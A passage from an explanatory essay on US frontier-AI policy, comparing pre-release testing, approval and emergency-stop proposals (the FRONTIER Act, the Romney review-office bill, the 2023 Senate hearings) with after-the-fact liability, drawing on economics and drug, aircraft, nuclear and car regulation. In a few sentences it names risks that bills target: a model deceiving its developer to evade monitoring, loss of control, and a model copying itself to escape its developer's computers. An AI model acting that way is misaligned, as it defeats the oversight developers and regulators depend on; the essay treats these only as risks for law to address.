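# Federal pre-market standards for frontier AI in the United States, and the case for liability after harm

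## What is in dispute and what federal law now allows

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most bills in Congress set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. In the United States, the company that builds such a model decides when to release it, and no federal statute sets safety standards that the model must meet first. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that Congress has enacted neither broad regulatory authority over AI nor prohibitions on it, only narrower provisions. Lawyers at Cravath, interviewed for Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), said much the same.

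Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed pre-market standards, meaning requirements a developer must meet before releasing a model. The rival view is that developers should be free to release models and pay for the harm they cause.

Suppose a company has trained a model, and its own tests suggest that the model could help an amateur break into a water utility's network. The company believes its safeguards will hold. At present, outsiders can run further tests only if the company consents, and no official has a power written specifically for stopping a release, even if those tests go badly. If the company releases the model and someone is hurt, the injured person will have to prove the case in court.

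### From voluntary access to damages

Voluntary access is the weakest arrangement, and it is the one now in use. A developer gives government testers access to its model, the testers report what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it. Nobody carries a burden of proof, because the results have no legal effect. The testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 CAISI evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. An executive order of June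 2026 added a voluntary framework for early government access.

Public disclosure is the next step up. According to the research group LawAI, "transparency" in these bills means publishing a safety framework, which describes how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks, and a model card, which accompanies the release of a particular model. The developer must publish by a set date, usually no later than release, but does not have to show that the model is safe. In a dispute, the enforcing official has to prove that the company failed to publish, published something false or, where the statute covers this, broke its own framework.

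Compulsory testing requires a company to run prescribed tests before release, or to hand the model to someone who will. The company does not have to pass, so a bad result only provides information unless the same law gives somebody the authority to act on it.

An independent assessor judges whether a company's safeguards are good enough. An auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a lax framework can pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, the assessor would be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body with a government licence. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the benchmark as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable chance of more than 50 deaths or serious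 injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The developer would have to open its records to the assessor at any time, before and after release. An assessor who found an imminent danger could not halt the model, only refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under a pre-release approval rule, releasing a model is unlawful until an authority approves it, rather than lawful by default, so the developer carries the burden and loses money with every week of delay. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, comes nearest to this among the current bills. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry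 out its recommendations before deploying. But if the government missed its deadline, the company could deploy anyway, so an understaffed reviewer would let models through rather than block them.

An emergency stop shifts the burden to the government, which must identify a danger in a particular model. The proposals differ on whether the government can suspend the model before the dispute is resolved. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model on a written finding, or provisionally on a preliminary one, and would then have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that would require the government to go to court first. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt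 the model, which would stay in use until the judge agreed.

Damages come last, after the harm, when the injured party sues and must prove the case. The developer's incentive to take care beforehand depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose and whether it could pay. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two congressional bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create new grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

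The ranking by strength is rough. An emergency stop is harsher than a review for the one model it applies to, but an approval rule affects every covered release. Most of the serious bills also combine these powers. The FRONTIER Act includes disclosure, independent assessment and emergency orders, but no approval step.

### Training, internal use and deployment

"Before release" can refer to more than one point, because a model passes through several stages and the bills attach duties to different ones. The company first trains the model. Its staff then use it internally to write code or do research, often well before launch. Deployment makes the model available to people outside the company.

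In the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these definitions affect when a developer's duties apply. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has begun to train a large enough model, so coverage can start before there is anything to test. To "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Providing it to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so a developer can send an unreleased model to testers without triggering the duties that apply to deployment. A large developer's safety framework must cover both the decision whether to deploy the model and the separate decision whether to use it internally.

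The second is included because a model can do damage without ever going on sale. The bill's "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), loss of control of the model, and deception by the model of its developer to evade monitoring, all of which could happen inside the company. A rule that applied only at deployment would come too late for these incidents, while one that applied at training would cover them but also regulate research. Some bills would regulate research anyway, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause all advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to oversee it.

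A company may also change how it deploys a model after release, by letting customers fine-tune it or by publishing its weights so that anyone can run a copy. The FRONTIER Act treats such steps as a "substantial modification" if they call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and the developer would then have to publish a new report.

### Why CAISI and NIST cannot compel a developer

A federal agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. NIST is a measurement laboratory that also helps industry write technical standards, which firms follow voluntarily or because a contract or some other law requires it. CAISI, which began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, has a weaker legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized it. When Commerce Secretary Howard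 Lutnick rebranded it in 2025, he said of its role, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The office was renamed again after the president ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its job is the same. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

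The office is also in poor shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office.

Putting the centre into law would fix some of this. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do so on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), and a broader House draft from the same month would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. Ten times the money would pay for far more testing, but the draft's guidelines and standards would still be voluntary, and the centre would have no power to block a launch.

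### What existing law already reaches

General federal statutes apply to frontier models, mostly indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misleads its customers about safety testing risks an enforcement action. However, the Commission has to prove the deception, and it has no technical standard for how safe a model should be. Federal criminal law punishes people who break into computers, whether or not they use AI, but it applies more readily to the intruder than to the company whose model the intruder used.

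The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and collect information from companies. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and a duty to report test results is much weaker than a duty to pass the tests.

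Export controls have proved the most powerful of these tools. They govern who abroad, and which foreign nationals in the United States, may receive sensitive technology. In June 2026, a government directive issued under them led Anthropic to switch off two released models for all users. The federal government can therefore stop a model, but it did so here through a law about foreign access, which contains no safety standard that a developer could have tried to meet in advance.

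State tort law applies after harm occurs. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of reasonable care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the injury. Product liability can spare the claimant from proving carelessness, but the claimant must then show that a "product" was defective, and courts have not settled when software counts as one. Causation is hard to prove under either theory if a criminal used the model as one tool among several. A judge can order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but only if a claimant shows that serious injury is imminent, which is hard to do from outside the company.

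States have also written laws for frontier developers, and the federal bills borrow heavily from them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register by 1 January 2027 and, from then on, to publish similar documents and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires official approval before a model is released. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a closely related frontier-safety statute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the most demanding proposals failed and the moderate ones became law. New York has since set up its own testing programme,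 but according to Engadget, the programme's researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly.

### How a bill moves, and what it does to state law

Many of the texts in this debate are not yet bills. Members of Congress publish a discussion draft for comment before they formally introduce it. Introduction gives it a number and sends it to committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House received the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 and referred it the same day to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. A committee may amend a bill and send it on, or take no action. The Senate can skip most of its steps and pass a measure by unanimous consent, but a single senator's objection defeats the attempt.

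A contested bill is harder to pass. It needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster and, if the president vetoes it, 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, according to Rob Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The November 2026 elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted to override, at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join them.

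Bills that have not passed when a Congress ends lapse and must be reintroduced. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that, before the Democratic majority takes over, House Republicans hope to pass a bill from the summer that would put CAISI into law.

Much of the bargaining concerns preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, Congress can override state rules with either a floor, which sets a minimum and leaves stricter state laws in force, or a ceiling, which bars states from going further. A moratorium instead pauses state authority for a time and need not put any federal standard in its place (Center for American Progress, 2025). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from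 a budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* contrasts that vote with the narrower preemption in the House draft of June 2026.

Narrower preemption still leaves much in dispute. The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state rules on the development of frontier models. It exempted laws on activities after deployment and laws "of general applicability," as quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Tort law is ordinarily generally applicable, so a federal ceiling on safety rules could leave injured people free to sue. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set a ceiling on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting by barring states from imposing new duties on developers in those areas. Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is now reworking it to displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. Lau and colleagues,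 citing Politico, report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change.

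## Rules before sale and damages after harm: the theory and older American examples

If a federal ceiling left tort law in place, damages would be the main restraint on developers wherever the federal standards were weak. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on four questions: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes the harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

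Firms usually understand their products better than regulators do, which is an argument for liability. A firm that expects to pay for harm chooses its own precautions, whereas a regulator has to choose them for every firm. A frontier developer has the training records and internal test results, while CAISI has what the developer gives it. This advantage is smaller for a disaster that has never happened, because no developer has an accident record to reason from, and an official who has tested five companies' models may know things that none of the five knows.

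Liability is also cheaper to administer. Courts cost little until something goes wrong, while pre-market review costs money for every release, including the harmless ones. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the saving is small compared with the harms in question.

Firms' limited ability to pay and the chance that they will never be sued both favor rules before sale. A court cannot collect more than the firm has, and victims may never sue if the harm is thinly spread, appears years later or is hard to trace to one company. For rare and very large harms, these two considerations matter most. Shavell concluded that typical torts can be left mainly to the courts, while activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

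Few economists treat regulation and liability as an either-or choice. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and firms may escape suit or be unable to pay.

### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and that a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But a developer worth $20 billion cannot lose more than $20 billion. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million, so it does better financially by skipping the safeguard, even though it knows the odds exactly and is legally liable for all the damage.

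Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) models the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if one happens. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay whether or not it was careful, a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L instead minimises x + p(x)y, as though the harm could not exceed its assets. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

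In the example, the decision changes at $50 billion:

| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the safeguard | Buys the $50 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 million | No |
| $20 billion | $20 million | No |
| $50 billion | $50 million | Indifferent |
| $100 billion or more | $100 million | Yes |

Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, even for the largest technology companies, which are worth far more than $50 billion. A disaster large enough to produce claims of that size would also erase much of the developer's market value.

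The table also assumes that victims always win. If they win only half the time, the threshold doubles to $100 billion. If they win less often than that, no firm buys the safeguard, however rich, because its expected payment stays below $50 million.

The liability rule also matters, because under negligence a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing. Care therefore removes its whole liability, whereas under strict liability it only reduces the risk of paying. Suppose a different safeguard costs $30 million and halves the risk, preventing $50 million of expected harm. It is worth having, but under strict liability a firm would buy it only if its assets exceeded $60 billion. Under negligence, $30 billion would be enough. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence induces proper care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. The proof assumes that courts know what proper care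 was, which is a lot to assume about a new technology.

Compulsory insurance, which some AI liability proposals include, can fix this problem if the insurer can check that the safeguard is there and works. If the $20 billion firm must buy $100 billion of cover at a fair price, its premium is $100 million without the safeguard and zero with it, so it buys the safeguard. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is $100 million either way, and the firm has no reason to spend anything on the safeguard. Insurance has then made things worse, because the uninsured firm would have spent up to $20 million to remove the risk. The premium would still have one good effect, since a firm that has to pay $100 million may decide against the release.

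Insurers may also refuse to write the policy. Epstein's *Products Liability* describes how Congress funded a mass vaccination programme against swine flu in 1976, but the manufacturers could not get comprehensive liability insurance because people might sue, claiming they had not been adequately warned of side effects. Congress got the programme moving by making the federal government the defendant in such suits.

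Shavell considers other solutions and finds a drawback in most of them. A minimum-assets rule would shut out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm of $100 million but not the full $100 billion. Extending liability to parent companies helps if they have money and can control what the firm does. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little else to lose, but criminal punishment is expensive. Direct safety regulation works immediately if the regulator can devise the right rule.

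### When the regulator is wrong

A regulator could order the $20 billion firm to buy the $50 million safeguard, but it might misjudge the risk. If it puts the chance of disaster at 0.01%, a tenth of the true figure, it will estimate the expected harm at $10 million and require nothing, and society will forgo a net gain of $50 million. If instead the true chance is 0.01% and the regulator believes it is 0.1%, the developer will spend $50 million to prevent $10 million of harm. The result is worse still if the regulator orders a safeguard that does not work, because the developer spends the money and the whole risk remains.

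Experience corrects such errors slowly when the harm is rare. If each release has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, there is about a 95% chance that 50 releases will cause none. A regulator would probably see no harm over that period whether it had been ten times too strict or ten times too lax.

Review also delays release. If a release is worth $2 million a day to the developer and its users, a 25-day wait cancels out the $50 million gained from the safeguard. Some of that benefit is only postponed, but if competitors will overtake the model within months, the delay shortens its useful life.

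Officials have reason to be slow, because one who approves a dangerous product will face the victims and probably a congressional committee. The people who would have gained from a product that came late, or never came, mostly do not know it. Established firms can gain from regulation because they can spread the fixed cost of compliance over larger sales, and they may come to prefer rules that keep smaller rivals out. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that tighter drug regulation was a major reason that developing medicines became more costly and risky, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies.

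Regulation can also increase activity. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, start from the fact that courts make mistakes. A careful firm may still lose a lawsuit, and if it cannot predict the outcome, it may stay out of a useful business. A safety standard set in advance can give it some certainty. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should sometimes protect the firm from tort liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Developers who ask for legal protection in return for meeting federal standards make a similar argument, but it depends on the standards being good.

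### Drug approval

Supporters of approval before release usually cite medicine as a model, and opponents usually cite it as a warning. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested for toxicity. More than 100 people died. The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug.

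Under the 1938 law, a manufacturer could sell a drug unless the FDA objected within at most 180 days. The American AI Security Act would set the same default. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe, Congress removed the time limit, made manufacturers wait for FDA approval, and required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the weaker 1938 law, although doctors had received it for experimental use.

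Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure the costs and benefits of the 1962 amendments. The number of new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a formula not previously sold, fell from an average of about 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 to about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall the law caused, Peltzman modeled drug introductions using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted the model to the years 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them.

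The law could still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs would have been useless. Peltzman reasoned that if manufacturers had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for their new drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them. He compared each drug's price and market share one year and four years after its introduction and found hardly any drop. He estimated that a typical year's new drugs before 1962 brought consumers a benefit of $43 million in the first year and waste of only $0.4 million. Overall, he estimated that the amendments cost consumers the equivalent of a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases. He thought an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect.

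The study is weaker evidence against pre-market review than people often take it to be. The FDA was already reviewing drugs for safety before 1962, so the study measures the cost of adding proof of effectiveness and dropping the deadline, not the cost of having review at all. Peltzman also set drug safety aside and wrote that the article's analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. He reported that his separate work on those cases made the amendments look more costly. Still, the 5% to 10% figure leaves out the kind of harm that matters most in the AI debate.

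His account of the decline is also open to question. The model is based on 15 annual observations, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even if Congress had not acted. Peltzman partly addressed this by comparing the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a relative fall of 54%, compared with the 66% shortfall his model estimates for the later period. He argued that the comparison with Britain understated the damage, because British firms also developed drugs for the American market.

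Peltzman's measure of waste is harder to defend, because a useless drug can keep its sales for years if most patients would have recovered anyway. After 1962 the FDA reviewed older drugs for evidence that they worked, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This makes it hard to believe that ineffective medicine was a trivial problem, but it does not directly refute Peltzman, because his main estimates left out most combination products, which expert reviewers were especially critical of.

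Later work has supported his concern about delay. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on more recent drug policy, estimates that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that when generic drugs could enter the market more easily after 2017, consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation.

In both the 1938 Act and the 1962 amendments, Congress required companies to use methods that scientists already had. Laboratories could feed a compound to animals and see whether it killed them before 1938. By 1962, researchers had spent well over a decade running randomised trials, which decide by chance which patients receive a drug and then compare the two groups. Researchers still dispute whether equivalent methods exist for frontier models. A drug trial tests a fixed compound, for a stated use, on the kind of people who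 will take it, but a general-purpose model has no single stated use. Nor can anyone run a randomised trial of the worst harms, which would fall on outsiders after somebody deliberately misused the model.

### Aircraft certification

Aircraft builders were using wind tunnels and piling sandbags on wings to find out how much load they could bear well before the Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department power to certify aircraft. Today the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new airliner meets detailed rules before an airline can carry passengers in it. The wing, for example, must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

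The FAA does not have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to confirm compliance on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX, which it certified in 2017, is the standard example of how this can fail. Boeing had added flight-control software (MCAS) that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power to move the tail than its earlier safety documents described, and FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

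An emergency power does little good if officials wait too long to use it. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, and its own analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it three days after the second crash.

The 737 MAX also poses a problem for the argument for liability. Boeing was rich enough to pay damages, the victims were easy to identify, and lawsuits were certain to follow a crash. The crashes cost the company more than $20 billion. In the worked example, a solvent firm that expects to pay damages takes the right precautions, but Boeing's managers either did not see the danger or did not act on it.

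The warning about delegation applies to AI better than the certification process does. Even the FRONTIER Act's independent assessors would depend on the developer's records to learn what had changed since the last assessment. The certification process relies on conditions that AI lacks. An airliner has one job, engineers understand the physics of how it fails, and the approved design stays the same until the manufacturer applies to change it. Developers cannot list everything a frontier model might do, and users keep finding new ways to combine it with other software.

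### Nuclear licensing and capped liability

Of these industries, nuclear power is the closest to the worked example, because a serious accident is very unlikely but could cost more than any operator owns. When Congress opened reactors to private companies in 1954, it required them to have a federal licence.

The tests were less mature than those for drugs or aircraft. Physicists could calculate how a reactor core would behave, and that summer government engineers in Idaho had deliberately destroyed a small experimental reactor to see what would happen. Nobody could do the same with a full-sized power station, so regulators made the applicant assume particular accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, and show by calculation that the plant would contain them. The first comprehensive study of the likelihood of a severe accident came out only in 1975, when dozens of reactors were already running.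 Supporters of AI licensing can fairly cite this as a case where the government did not wait for a complete science of risk.

Licensing of nuclear plants came with a limit on damages. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant, and companies were unwilling to build on those terms. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government indemnity and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress later moved most of the burden from taxpayers to the industry. Each operator now buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the operators must contribute to a common pool. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion.

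With a $16 billion cap in the worked example, the expected payment is $16 million, and the operator that caused the accident would pay only part of it. That is far too little to justify a $50 million safeguard. The pool ensures that victims receive something and gives operators a reason to care about safety at each other's plants, but prevention depends mostly on licensing. Price-Anderson is therefore weak support for relying on damages alone. It also shows that lawmakers may cap liability once an industry says it cannot proceed without protection.

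Critics blame strict licensing for much of the expense of American nuclear reactors, and so for some of the pollution from the coal plants that ran in their place, although construction problems and interest rates also contributed. A similar regime for AI would face a different practical problem, because anyone with a model's weights can copy it in hours. A reactor takes years to build, needs controlled fuel and stays at one address, where federal inspectors can work full-time.

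### Cars: self-certification and recalls

Car makers do not need government approval before they sell a car. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the federal government sets safety standards, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some of the cars to check. A manufacturer that issues a false certificate breaks the law. If the agency finds a violation or a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles and, since 1974, fix them free of charge.

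This arrangement depends on clear tests. The 1966 Act requires standards to be stated in objective terms, and it directed the government to base the first ones on existing standards. Manufacturers had been crashing cars into barriers since the 1930s, and engineering bodies had written specifications for parts such as seat belts and brakes. A manufacturer can run the required crash test, measure the forces on the dummy and know whether the car passes. A developer required to certify that a model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk would have no such measurement to rely on.

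The Act also leaves manufacturers that meet a federal standard open to common-law liability, although the Supreme Court has held that some standards displace lawsuits that would conflict with them. The Takata airbag failures show why both rules and damages can be necessary. Takata's inflators could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver, and the American recall grew to about 67 million inflators. Takata went bankrupt in 2017, but recall duties also applied to the car makers that had installed the inflators, so solvent companies remained responsible for replacing them.

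Recalls work for cars partly because car accidents are common and mostly small. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. A defect usually shows up as a pattern of similar crashes, so the government can act before most of the affected vehicles have hurt anyone. If the first serious AI accident is also the catastrophe, regulators will have no earlier pattern to act on. A recall also works only if the maker can reach the product. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, much faster than a car maker can repair a fleet, but it cannot withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

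## 2023 to 2025: from licence proposals to the first mandatory testing bill

On 16 May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Senator Lindsey Graham said that building a nuclear plant requires a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied that his company had been calling for it.

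Altman's plan, as recorded in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, had three parts. A new agency would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Safety standards would include specific tests that a model had to pass before deployment, such as tests of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Outside experts would audit compliance. This amounts to a pre-release approval rule. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and not for the models of 2023.

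Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a review like the FDA's before any product reached a hundred million people. The developer would make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits outweighed the harms, and qualified outsiders would check it. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted a new agency was needed. She preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing bodies, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Hirono doubted that regulating by use would work for a general-purpose model, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

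Graham saw licences and lawsuits as compatible. He said people can sue the maker of a bad ladder, but there are also standards for making ladders. He asked Altman whether someone harmed by OpenAI's tool could sue the company. Altman said that the legal question was beyond his expertise but that companies should have clear responsibility. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

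The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short outline that September, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The outline proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The second category would have covered many firms that never train a frontier model.

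The framework was softer than Altman's plan on testing. To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, but the outline did not require each model to pass a test. A company could apparently test a model, get a bad result and keep its licence, unless the oversight body wrote a stricter rule. The senators also wanted victims to be able to sue, and wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, does not protect AI companies.

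Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The two senators' bill on frontier models came two years later and did not include a licensing requirement.

### Reports by executive order, tests by agreement

President Biden acted without waiting for Congress, mainly by using a power to collect information. Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November 2023, told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious security risks. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done about those flaws.

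Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had already carried out, so one that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had nothing to report on that risk. The reporting section also did not give the Commerce Department the power to hold back a model because of what a report contained.

The order's interim threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a figure that later bills copied. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The Commerce Secretary could revise these technical conditions without congressional approval. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

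President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A note in Counsel Stack's copy of the US Code lists the revocation as item (ggg) in a longer order.

Meanwhile, the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, had begun testing models with their developers' consent. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before launch, and published their findings in November and December, after both models were available. Because the agreements depended on the companies' consent rather than on Biden's order, revoking the order did not end them.

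### A review office that could forbid release

In December 2024, a month before the revocation, five senators proposed a much stronger law: Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and the independent Angus King. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official, with an authorization of $50 million.

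The office would first design an evaluation. It would set a baseline for how far a person could get towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model, and the evaluation would measure how much the model added. The developer would run the evaluation itself and send in the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy the model.

The head of the office could then open a review and would have 90 days to complete it. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, the office could prohibit its deployment. It would have to explain the decision, and the developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Other violations carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

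The developer would have produced the evidence, but stopping a release required a finding by the office. The 1938 drug law was similar, but it made the manufacturer wait while the FDA considered the application, and Romney's bill had no explicit waiting period. The bill banned the deployment of models the office had prohibited but not of those still under review, so a developer that had done its evaluation could apparently give notice and release the model the next day. The Commerce Secretary might have closed this gap through regulations on timing, which the bill allowed.

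Another drafting problem was that the bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", an odd condition for a review meant to happen before users get access. A court could read the phrase to include models that a company was about to make accessible, but Congress could have avoided the argument with a few extra words.

The office also could not require evaluations for risks outside the five categories. It could have required Altman's test for a model that escapes its developer's control only if it could describe escape as a cyber risk. This limit kept the bill close to traditional national security concerns, which probably helped it attract sponsors from both parties, but it left out much of what worried the people who had asked for licences.

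In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy called it the first federal bill to provide "robust oversight" of frontier systems. The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December, which left almost no time to pass it before that Congress ended on 3 January and Romney retired. It still proposed compulsory testing nine months before the better-known Hawley-Blumenthal bill did.

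### S. 2938, clause by clause

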